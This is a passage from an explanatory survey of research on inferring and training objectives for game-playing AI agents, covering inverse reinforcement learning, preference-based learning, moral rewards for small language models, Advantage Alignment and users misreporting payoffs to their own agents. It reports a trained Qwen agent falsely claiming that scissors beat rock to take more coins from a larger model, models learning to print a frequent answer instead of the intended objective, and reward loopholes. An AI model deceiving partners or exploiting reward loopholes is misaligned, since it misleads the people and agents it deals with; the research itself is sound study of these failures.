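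Agents in the matrix games did better than the accuracy of their labels would suggest, but an agent in Kwon and colleagues' negotiation task did worse. One user wanted a "versatile" negotiator, one that never makes the same proposal twice. A network trained on three examples labelled 96% of negotiations as not versatile. Since about 70% were not, its labelling accuracy was similar to GPT-3's. But the agent trained on the network's labels did clearly worse than the one trained on GPT-3's, because it was almost never rewarded and so had little to learn from. Across the negotiation styles, the network needed hundreds more examples to label as accurately as GPT-3 did with three.

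### What mutual cooperation leaves open

An observer could also try to infer the objective from behaviour, without labels. Suppose two players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma round after round. Their behaviour fits total welfare, equality and Rawlsian fairness, as well as "never defect first", a rule that doesn't depend on payoffs. To tell these apart, the observer needs to know how Row ranks the other cells or what Row does when its partner defects.

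| Evidence about Row | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Never defect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 or 1, 1? | 3, 3 | Equally good | 3, 3 | Rule doesn't apply |
| 0, 4 or 1, 1? | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Rule doesn't apply |
| Partner is sure to defect but hasn't yet | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Partner has defected and is sure to do so again | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Either |

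A patient selfish player whose partner uses GRIM will cooperate in every round too. To detect the selfishness, the observer needs to pair that player with a partner who cooperates no matter what. A selfish player would then defect, while a player following any of the four columns would not.

None of these situations comes up while both players keep cooperating, so an observer can learn little about why reliable cooperators cooperate. To find out, an experimenter would have to add a partner scripted to defect, or ask the players about outcomes that never happened.

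### Inverse reinforcement learning in games

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal. Even with one agent, many rewards fit the same behaviour. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) point out in *Computational Rationalization* that a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour look rational.

The observer usually assumes that the players are in equilibrium. If both cooperate, Row's reward for mutual cooperation must be at least as large as its reward for defecting alone, and the same must be true for Column. These two inequalities involve only four of the eight rewards in a two-by-two game.

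The inequalities do exclude some rewards. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma rules out self-interest. It is consistent with a reward equal to the sum of the payoffs (6 for cooperating, 4 for defecting) or to the lower payoff (3 for cooperating, 0 for defecting). Mutual defection is consistent with self-interest, equality and a reward equal to the lower payoff. Of the rewards considered here, it excludes only the sum, because a player could have raised the sum from 2 to 4 by cooperating.

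Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much one equilibrium leaves open. Suppose an observer sees two hunters go after the stag together. Both of these reward tables fit:

| Cell of the Stag Hunt | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only Row hunts stag | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Only Column hunts stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
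| Both hunt hare | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first table, hunting stag is better whatever the partner does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. The second has two new equilibria, in which only one player hunts stag. Agents trained on it could end up with rewards of 2 and −1, even though it perfectly explains the original hunters' behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring a reward to explain every equilibrium of the original game. But an observer usually sees only one equilibrium, and in large games even one can be too hard to compute.

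Players reveal more about their rewards when they choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. In one model of such play, the probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its expected reward divided by λ, where a larger λ means more random play. In one of Freihaut and Ramponi's examples, two hunters with different λ choose stag with probabilities 0.78 and 0.89. An observer who knows both values of λ, and knows that the game is symmetric, can work out that hunting stag earns about 3 more than hunting hare if the partner hunts stag, and about 1 less if the partner hunts hare. The observer still can't determine the rewards themselves, because a player's choices depend only on the differences in expected reward between its own actions.

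This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to maximise total welfare. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma and subtract 3 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates:

| Altered game | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the altered game, defecting still gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Selfish players in a one-shot game would therefore make the same choices, and the same mistakes, in both games. But mutual defection produces the largest total payoff in the altered game and the smallest in the original. An observer could watch a million one-shot games and predict the next one perfectly without learning whether Row benefits when Column cooperates. Repeated play could help, because neither player in the altered game has any reason to reward the other's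 cooperation.

Freihaut and Ramponi found that an observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each reward is the sum of one part that depends on Row's action and one that depends on Column's. The observer can then infer from Column's choices how they affect Row, because Column loses whatever Row gains. But every cell of a zero-sum game has the same total welfare, so this doesn't help a user who wants to maximise it.

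### Predicting play without knowing the reward

Waugh and colleagues tackle the easier task of predicting what players will do. They use regret, the amount a player could have gained by switching to another action. Their method looks for predictions that would cause the players no more regret than their observed behaviour does, whatever weights the players give to a known list of features. Many predictions usually qualify, so the method picks the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow.

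They tested it on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home, which gives more than 16,000 possible outcomes. The features were travel time, distance, fuel and time spent standing still. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Estimating the probability of each outcome directly from the data took about 10,000 observations to become more accurate than the method.

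The researchers then changed the game by adding a road, adding a driver, making fuel more important or putting construction on the main road. They measured prediction error with log-loss, where lower is better. Their method scored between 2.97 and 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a simpler model based on the same features. Predictions that matched the true behaviour would have scored about 2.7.

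The simulated drivers were in equilibrium and cared about features on the method's list, so the method's main assumptions held by design. Real drivers may care about something not on the list. The method also estimates what the drivers want, which may not be what the city wants. It could help a planner forecast traffic on a new road, but the planner would still have to decide which traffic pattern is best.

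### Asking which outcome is better

Preferences can provide information that observed play doesn't. Someone in Row's position can say whether they prefer (3, 3) or (0, 4), two cells that differ only in Column's action.

Developers use such comparisons to train language models in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward to their choices, and the model trains on that reward. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that someone prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* as

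e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + e^*r*(*y*)),

where *r* is the reward. If *x* is worth one point more than *y*, people choose it about 73% of the time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended this to games in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their data are pairs of recorded plays, labelled with which of the two each player prefers. The task is to find a Nash equilibrium from these records alone.

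With a single agent, it's enough for the data to cover the best way of behaving, because the learner can avoid whatever the data don't cover. Zhang and colleagues proved that this isn't enough in a game. Their counterexample has two possible games, and in both, Column loses whatever Row gains:

| Cell | Row's reward in game 1 | Row's reward in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top, right | 1 | 0 |
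| Bottom, left | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom, right | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In game 1, Row does better with top and Column with left, so the equilibrium is top-left. In game 2, Row does better with bottom and Column with right, so the equilibrium is bottom-right. If the data compare only these two cells, the players' preferences between them are random, because both cells are worth 0.5 in both games. More comparisons of the same cells won't help distinguish the games.

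Any answer must therefore be wrong in at least one of the games. If Row plays top with probability *p* and Column plays left with probability *q*, the players' possible gains from switching total 0.5(2 − *p* − *q*) in game 1 and 0.5(*p* + *q*) in game 2. These two totals add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

Data on top-right and bottom-left would be enough to resolve this. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023), Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner can find an approximate equilibrium if the data cover an equilibrium and every outcome that either player could reach by deviating from it alone. They call this unilateral coverage. This condition requires data on the equilibrium's entire row and column in the payoff table, which is three of the four cells in a two-by-two game and 19 of 100 in a ten-by-ten game. The paper also shows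 that less coverage can sometimes be enough, because the learner may need data only on the most promising deviation.

An equilibrium may not be what the user wanted, though. If the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma label outcomes by their own payoffs, the learner will reach mutual defection even with perfect data on all four cells. A user who wants mutual cooperation, which pays each player 3, could instead have people compare outcomes by total payoff.

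### Does coverage matter in practice?

Zhang and colleagues tested their idea with simulated preferences in four environments, including Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents. They kept the amount of data fixed and varied which agents produced it. In the table below, each "mixed pair" is an expert playing with a weaker agent, which is roughly what unilateral deviation means.

| Source of the Overcooked data | Main method | MABCQ, another learner |
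|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 3 | 1 |
| Three parts experts, one part random play | 35 | 50 |
| Two parts experts, one part mixed pairs, one part random play | 222 | 215 |
| Equal parts experts, mixed pairs, weaker agents and random play | 239 | 239 |

Replacing some of the expert data with mixed pairs raised the main method's score from 35 to 222. This fits the theory, but the expert data may have failed for a simpler reason. When every recording shows two experts cooking well, a learner can infer little about what makes cooking good by comparing recordings. The results also varied by environment and learner. In a landmark-covering task, the mixture made little difference to the main method, and in a chasing game that required precise movement, expert data mattered more than variety. A third learner scored only 17 in Overcooked with the most varied data and 0 with the rest.

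Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who changes a share ε of the data. They measure the damage as the total the players could gain by deviating from the learned behaviour. When the data cover everything well, their upper limit on this gain grows almost in proportion to ε. With unilateral coverage alone, it grows with √ε, so cutting the corrupted share to a quarter only halves that part of the limit. Unilateral coverage needs much less data, but its known guarantees against corruption are weaker.

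The algorithms behind both limits would take too long to run in practice. Nika and colleagues offer a faster one that aims for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's action is set by a shared random signal, and no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action instead. They describe research on multi-agent learning from human feedback as "remarkably limited".

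### Rewards from a conversation

All these methods assume that people already know what they prefer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that people often work out their preferences during the process. In their system, a user names a value, such as respectfulness, and comments on a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model (GPT-3.5) guesses which features the user cares about and suggests others to consider. After the user replies, the system asks about the example it is least sure of. It then uses the whole conversation to prompt a language model to label new behaviour, much as in Kwon and colleagues' method.

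In the first study, 21 participants judged whether an agent gathering apples among three others behaved respectfully. In the second, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers compared the system with a version that left out the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person.

| Agreement with the participant's own labels | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
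|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Participants disagreed widely about what counted as respect. One cared only whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, three others each weighed seven features, and only one pair of participants used the same set of features. A network trained on their pooled labels did no better than chance. Participants agreed more about the car, and on that task both networks easily outperformed the conversation-based method.

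The benefit of reflection is less certain than the first two rows suggest. Participants labelled the test scenarios after talking to the reflective system, and several said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The version without dialogue may have lost points because it did not have access to the conversations in which they changed their minds.

The studies measured only labelling accuracy. Blair and colleagues didn't train an agent on any of these rewards, and their participants judged one agent's behaviour at a time. If several agents were each trained on a different participant's idea of respect, researchers would still need to check whether behaviour that all those participants accept is stable, and whether the agents would learn it.

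## What happens when language models are trained on matrix-game objectives?

In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, a language model supplied the reward and a separate, much smaller network learned from it. A language model can also be the learner. The developer puts a payoff table into a prompt, treats the model's answer as a move, scores the move with a formula and adjusts the model so that high-scoring moves become more likely. The wording of the prompt and the reward can then each give the model an objective, and these objectives can conflict.

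### Four rewards for one small model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each prompt contained the payoff table, both players' last moves and a question about which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points". The prompts labelled cooperating "action1" and defecting "action2", without naming the game. The model lost 6 points of reward for any answer other than these two.

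They trained separate copies on four rewards. The last column gives the results against an opponent that always played tit-for-tat.

| Training | Reward in each round | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Own payoff | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated last round, otherwise 0 | Almost never to defect after cooperation, and to cooperate in general |
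| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | To cooperate |
| Game plus deontological | Own payoff, minus 3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated last round | To cooperate half the time, and to avoid defecting after cooperation |

The researchers trained the model with PPO, which makes answers more likely if they scored better than expected and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of five rounds each, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The researchers left out some early runs in which the model never gave a usable answer. They also trained pairs of models against each other in episodes of three rounds, with similar results but slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

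The deontological reward is 0 for either action after the opponent defects, a tie that also arose in the researchers' 2023 study of moral rewards. In these cases, the model mostly cooperated during training but mostly defected in later tests with a random opponent and new names for the actions. Both responses earn the maximum reward, so a user who wanted the model to forgive would have to include forgiveness in the reward.

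Tennant and colleagues tested whether training could undo selfishness by training some models on their own payoffs for 500 episodes and then on one of the two purely moral rewards for another 500. Cooperation rose, but not to the level that 1,000 episodes of moral training had produced. These models had only half as much moral training, so the gap doesn't show that selfish habits are hard to undo. A fairer comparison would be with a purely moral model after its first 500 episodes.

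### Why did the selfish model defect against tit-for-tat?

A patient player does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat than by defecting, as the earlier calculation showed. Even over the five rounds of a training episode, steady cooperation earns 15 and steady defection earns 8 if tit-for-tat starts by cooperating. Tennant and colleagues describe defection as a classic Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but that is true of a single round, not of these five-round episodes.

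The most likely explanation is that the training credited each move only with its immediate payoff. The researchers used the PPO program in the TRL software library, mostly with default settings. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, note that the library's default program works only for tasks in which each answer is a separate episode with its own immediate reward. They wrote a modified version so that a model could learn from the total payoff of a 20-round game.

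If only the immediate payoff counts, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection one round later, so the punishment lowers the score of a different move. The learner is then effectively playing a series of one-shot games with information about the previous round. This is an inference from the software, but the utilitarian result is also consistent with it, since cooperating immediately adds 2 to the players' combined payoff.

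Counting later payoffs might not have been enough to produce cooperation against another learner. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of the same Gemma model on the payoffs of whole games, and both still ended up defecting, with an average payoff of 1. Unlike tit-for-tat, an untrained partner doesn't reciprocate from the beginning.

Against tit-for-tat, the selfish model, trained on its own points, earned fewer points than the utilitarian model, trained on both players' points. The selfish model settled on defection, which earned it about 1 point a round, while the utilitarian model earned about 3.

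### The combined reward allows permanent defection

The combined reward looks like a sensible compromise. The agent may pursue its own payoff as long as it doesn't betray a cooperator. Written out, it gives the agent these amounts:

| Opponent's last move | Opponent's current move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
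| Defected | Cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Defected | Defects | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating is better by 2 after the opponent cooperates, and defecting is better by 1 after the opponent defects. An agent that maximises its immediate reward will therefore copy its opponent's last move, as tit-for-tat does.

Suppose two such agents have just defected against each other. Both defect again, and neither would gain immediately by switching. Because neither has cooperated, neither can be penalized for betraying a cooperator. They can keep defecting forever without ever incurring the penalty, while earning the lowest total payoff in the table. Had they started from mutual cooperation, they would have kept cooperating and earned three times as much.

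Raising the penalty from 3 to 300 would have no effect here, because it applies only after cooperation and the agents have stopped cooperating. They need an incentive to start again.

Copying would also explain why the trained model cooperated about half the time without breaking the rule. Each episode began with a random pair of previous moves, so the opponent's last move would have been cooperation about half the time.

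The rule also has a loophole, because it forbids defection only against a player who cooperated in the previous round. If the random start has one player cooperating and the other defecting, an agent that copies tit-for-tat will take turns defecting with it. In every second round the agent defects while tit-for-tat cooperates, so the agent gets 4 and tit-for-tat gets 0. The agent is not penalized, because tit-for-tat defected in the round before.

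### Cooperating where it lowers the total

Tennant and colleagues then tested whether the trained models' values generalized to other games. They used five payoff tables, including the original one, and an opponent that moved at random. They also renamed the actions "action3" and "action4", with action3 standing for cooperation.

In Chicken, the payoffs are 4 and 1 if only one driver swerves, so the total is larger (5) than if both swerve (4). In "Defective Coordination", the players get 1 each if both choose action3, 4 each if both choose action4, and nothing if they differ.

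An agent that wants the largest total should choose whichever action gives the higher expected total. If the opponent picks each action half the time, those totals are:

| Game | Expected total from action3 ("cooperate") | Expected total from action4 ("defect") |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky (Battle of the Sexes) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
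| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model almost always cooperated in every game. In the first four games, no other action would have served the utilitarian objective better, so a program that always printed "action3" would also have looked utilitarian. Only Defective Coordination can be used to distinguish a utilitarian model from such a program, and in that game the model chose the action with a quarter of the other action's expected total payoff.

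So the model had learned an action rather than the objective. Every training prompt contained the same payoff table, in which cooperating always raises the total by 2, so a model could have earned the highest reward by always cooperating and ignoring the table. Tennant and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, and add that the model may have been unable to take its opponent's last move into account.

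Success was measured by moral regret, the largest moral reward available in the game minus what the agent received. The deontological model had very little deontological regret in any of the games. But its rule doesn't depend on payoffs, so a new payoff table doesn't make the rule harder to follow. In Defective Coordination, following it means answering action3 with action3, which brings at most 1 each when 4 each was available. The utilitarian model did equally well on deontological regret because it never defected, and the rule only restricts when an agent may defect.

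### What the model learned about the labels

In another test, Tennant and colleagues restored the original action names but swapped their meanings, so that action2 now meant cooperating. The table in the prompt showed the new meanings. Because the models had learned which name to print regardless of its meaning, the selfish model kept choosing action2 and appeared highly moral, while the models with moral training looked worse than before.

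The models behaved much as before when the actions had new names, which suggests they had learned more than which name to pick. Reversing only the rows or only the columns of the table also made little difference. But when both were reversed, the selfish models picked the cooperative action as often as they had previously picked the other one, and seemed more cooperative than the moral models. The researchers suggest that the models had attached a meaning to the relative order of the two names.

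This association came from the experiment's own training, whereas GPT-3's trouble with scrambled payoffs probably came from its pretraining text. Retraining the selfish model with the names reversed from the start led to the same near-total defection, so the model can learn to associate either name with defecting. Varying the names, the order and the payoffs during training would have made the shortcuts useless.

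### Which objective counts as the stated one?

The prompt asked for the highest score whichever of the four rewards was used. If that request is the stated objective, the utilitarian reward trained the model to do something else. If the stated objective is the researchers' reward formula, the model did what they wanted in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the question at the end of the prompt was a distraction.

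A developer might want the formula to override a user's request, for example to build an agent that won't betray a cooperator even when its user asks for points. But that tests whether the agent follows its developer, whereas a user of the finished system would want to know whether changing the request changes the agent's behaviour.

The experiment can't answer that, because the question about points stayed the same while the rewards changed. A better test would be to give a trained model the same Prisoner's Dilemma twice against a random opponent, asking first for its own highest score and then for the highest total. The model should defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. Tennant and colleagues told an untrained model that it was a utilitarian who wanted to maximise the sum of the payoffs, but their prompt still ended with a request for the highest score. The model gave too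 few usable answers for them to see any effect.

### Ordinary training turns larger models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models of roughly four to eight billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Their method credited each move with the discounted payoffs of all later rounds, so it should have been able to discover the benefits of reciprocity. Each game lasted ten rounds:

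- A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma paid 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defected. The actions were called A and B.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both know all the values. They make their proposals at the same time.
- In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages before making proposals.

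If the two players' demands add up to more than the supply, they share it in proportion to what they asked for. In Trust-and-Split, two players who each demand all ten coins get five each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. Giving all the coins to the player with the winning hand would have produced 100. Each player has the winning hand half the time, so each earns an average of 27.5 a round if both always demand everything, and 50 if they always give all the coins to the winning hand.

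In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' average payoffs started above the greedy level, and reinforcement learning lowered them to it. The same happened in the other games, although some models initially played too poorly to cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

Each agent learned from its own payoff, so the reward matched the goal of a user who wanted their agent to earn as much as possible. A repeated game also has cooperative equilibria, but the learners settled on a worse outcome, as the naive learners in Foerster and colleagues' experiments had.

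Training on the sum of both payoffs fixed this when two agents trained that way played each other, with each earning 49.9 in Trust-and-Split. But against a greedy agent, an agent trained that way earned only 17.5, while the greedy agent earned 50.6.

### How Advantage Alignment works

LOLA, the method that taught small agents to reciprocate, is impractical for language models because its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper relative called Advantage Alignment. It uses each move's advantage, which is how much better things went after the move than expected. Write *A*¹ and *A*² for the two agents' advantages. Ordinary training makes agent 1's move in round *t* more or less likely in proportion to *A*¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

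*A*¹ₜ + βγ*A*²ₜ(γ*A*¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*¹ₜ₋₂ + …),

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The bracket measures how well agent 1 has done recently. If it has done well, the extra term favours moves that help the other agent. If it has done badly, the term favours moves that hurt the other agent.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for its partner. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If we look back only one round and agent 1's advantage in that round was 2, the extra term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.43. Adding this to −1 gives 1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the sum is −3.43 and training makes cooperation less likely. Ordinary training would discourage cooperation in both cases.

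The agents' rewards are still their own payoffs. Training requires the other agent's payoffs to calculate *A*², but the agents train against copies of themselves, half the time against earlier versions. A user therefore doesn't need access to the agent that theirs will eventually meet, and the finished agent acts only on what it can observe. This is an advantage over remedies that require someone to set both players' rewards.

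Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way with eight seeds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with one another and with an unconditional cooperator, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. The other games gave these average payoffs per round:

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
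| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment agents do well with one another and lose little to greedy partners. They also exploit partners who always cooperate, so they are pursuing neither equality nor the largest total. When the partner is greedy in Trust-and-Split, the players' combined payoffs are 68.1 with the exploited cooperator and 56.2 with the Advantage Alignment agent. A user who cared only about the largest total should therefore prefer the exploited cooperator. Most users would probably prefer the Advantage Alignment agent, which suggests that "maximise total welfare" isn't quite what most people want from their own agent.

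The researchers also tested whether a new agent could learn to exploit a frozen one. They trained a Qwen agent on Trust-and-Split against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to take more than its share, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. This result also supports the earlier explanation of the selfish Gemma model, because here a learner that counted later payoffs did learn to cooperate with a partner that plays much like tit-for-tat.

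Without the extra term, agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma earned 1.0 per round instead of 2.96. The other parts of the method mattered in particular games. Removing the earlier versions as opponents lowered the Split No-Comm score from 111 to 83. In Trust-and-Split, scores fell from 41 to 27 when the researchers stopped comparing each game only with others that had the same random hands. Each of these tests used three seeds.

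Training was unreliable. Two of the eight seeds in Trust-and-Split ended at the greedy payoff. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, so the 41.6 in the table represents neither group well. In the bad runs, the models gradually stopped following the answer format. When the researchers used the same settings to train Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, all three seeds ended up producing malformed text. The researchers also chose β separately for each game, as the smallest value that reliably steered training away from greedy play. That is reasonable engineering, but it requires someone to recognise the bad outcome and tune against it.

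Shaping another learner can harm it as well as help it. Garcia Segura and colleagues built a "shaper", a Gemma model that sees a running count of past outcomes and updates only after its opponent has updated several times. This lets it learn how its moves change what the opponent learns. The shaper steered ordinary learners into exploitable play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and towards better coordination in the Stag Hunt.

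### Training on worked answers

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning instead of trial and error. They calculated the best answer to each game from a formula, wrote out the reasoning and trained GPT-4o to imitate it.

They made two agents. The rational one maximises its own expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other player. The moral one follows an idea from Kant and also asks what it would get if the other player used the same strategy. Its utility is

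(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other did the same,

with κ = 0.5. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3(1 − κ)*q* + 3κ, and defecting is worth 3(1 − κ)*q* + 1. The moral agent cooperates if κ is above 1/3, whatever it believes about the other player.

The training examples came from a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each agent had 400 examples, all with different payoffs, so the same answer couldn't be right every time. Lu and colleagues then tested both agents on six versions of this game and on two games the agents hadn't been trained on, with 50 sessions for each. One was the Trust Game, in which one player can invest money with another, who can return some of it or keep it all. The other was a version of the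 Ultimatum Game in which the Proposer can offer only an equal split or a fixed unequal one.

| How often the player... | People | GPT-4o | Rational | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Cooperates after defection | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Returns money in the Trust Game | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
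| Accepts an offer in the Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The moral agent shows the clearest sign of having learned an objective. In one version of the sequential game, mutual cooperation gives each player 45, while defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 90 and the cooperator 10, an average of 50. Each player is equally likely to move first, so everyone would do better on average by cooperating when moving first and defecting when moving second. The moral agent's rate of cooperating after cooperation was 0.32 in that version and 1.00 in the other five, where mutual cooperation yields more than 50. Gemma's utilitarian model, trained on a single payoff table, showed no such sensitivity to the payoffs.

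The rational agent is less convincing. It correctly defected whenever it moved second, but it cooperated every time it moved first. Under the beliefs used to create the training examples, cooperating first was the best move in only one of the six versions. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too many cases in which it was correct. Like Gemma, the agent seems to have learned a frequent answer along with, or instead of, the reason for it.

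In some cases, the training transferred poorly to the other two games. A selfish player in the Trust Game should never return money, but the rational agent returned it 55% of the time. In the Ultimatum Game, it refused every offer of 15 points out of 100, although refusing left it with only 10. The moral agent also refused nearly all of these offers, even though accepting also scores higher under its formula. GPT-4o accepted fewer offers after this training than before.

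Lu and colleagues also estimated the value of κ that best explained each agent's choices. The estimate for the moral agent was 0.41, fairly close to the intended 0.5. The estimate for the rational agent was 0.17, further from the intended 0 than the original GPT-4o's 0.05.

Telling GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral did not work either. It cooperated often under both instructions, and its choices depended little on the payoffs. The same 400 examples might affect a newer model quite differently. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in the sequential game, even without special training.

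*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) goes beyond two-player matrix games to include games about shared resources and public goods. It reports that in two of these, a Qwen model never achieved the group's goal before optimisation, but succeeded at high rates after being optimised for a social objective. Across the paper's games, however, more of the intended cooperative behaviour did not always bring more success or welfare.

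*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) tests trained models on new games as well as new opponents, because a model may memorise the conventions of its training games or exploit one partner's habits. Testing only with new opponents wouldn't have revealed the problem with the utilitarian Gemma model, because cooperating raises the total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma whoever the partner is.

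## Does it pay a user to tell their own agent the truth?

A user who wants a high payoff can treat the instructions to their own agent as a move in the game. For instance, a firm might tell its software that its costs are lower than they are. The software will then produce more, and a rival's software will adapt.

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes a meta-game in which each user reports payoffs to their own agent. The agents then play each other for many rounds, each learning from the payoffs its user reported, and the users receive their average *true* payoffs. Honesty here means only reporting the true payoffs.

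The agents minimise regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Their regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent learns to defect. It never tries to reward or punish the other agent, so it won't discover tit-for-tat.

### A profitable misreport

These payoffs reproduce the equilibria in Kolumbus and Nisan's two-by-two example. (Column's payoffs in the bottom row are illustrative, since only the difference between them affects play.)

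| True payoffs | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Row plays bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Row gets one point more from bottom than from top, whatever Column does. If both users are honest, Row's agent learns to play bottom, Column's agent responds with left, and Row gets 2. Row would do better if Column played right, but Column's agent will play right only if Row plays top at least half the time.

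Suppose Row's user reports that top-left is worth 5 instead of 1. Row's agent now does better with top against left and with bottom against right, so no single cell is stable. Over time, play averages out to a mixed equilibrium. Row plays top half the time, which makes left and right equally good for Column. Column plays left with the probability *q* that makes Row's reported payoffs equal:

5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so *q* = 1/4.

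In true payoffs, top then earns 2.5 on average and bottom earns 3.5. Row plays each half the time, so it averages 3 instead of 2. A bigger exaggeration raises Row's average further. If Row's user reports a value of *c*, *q* is 1/(*c* − 1), so for very large *c* Column almost always plays right and Row's average approaches 3.5.

Column's agent never receives the false number and responds only to Row's moves. The misreport works by making Row's agent play an action that loses its user a point each time. Column's agent responds by moving to the right, which gains Row's user more than the lost point.

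Column's user can misreport too, by raising the value of top-left from 3 to just under 4. The average payoffs then approach 3 for Row and 4 for Column, which is better for both than honesty.

### Why the trick fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Kolumbus and Nisan's first theorem generalises the example using the Stackelberg outcome, the result when one player commits to an action first and the other gives its best reply. Suppose a player has a dominant strategy, but the Stackelberg outcome with that player committing first differs from the honest equilibrium. The player's user then gains by misreporting, as long as the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. In the proof, the user reports payoffs that make the committed action look dominant. In the example, Row's agent would always play top and earn 3.

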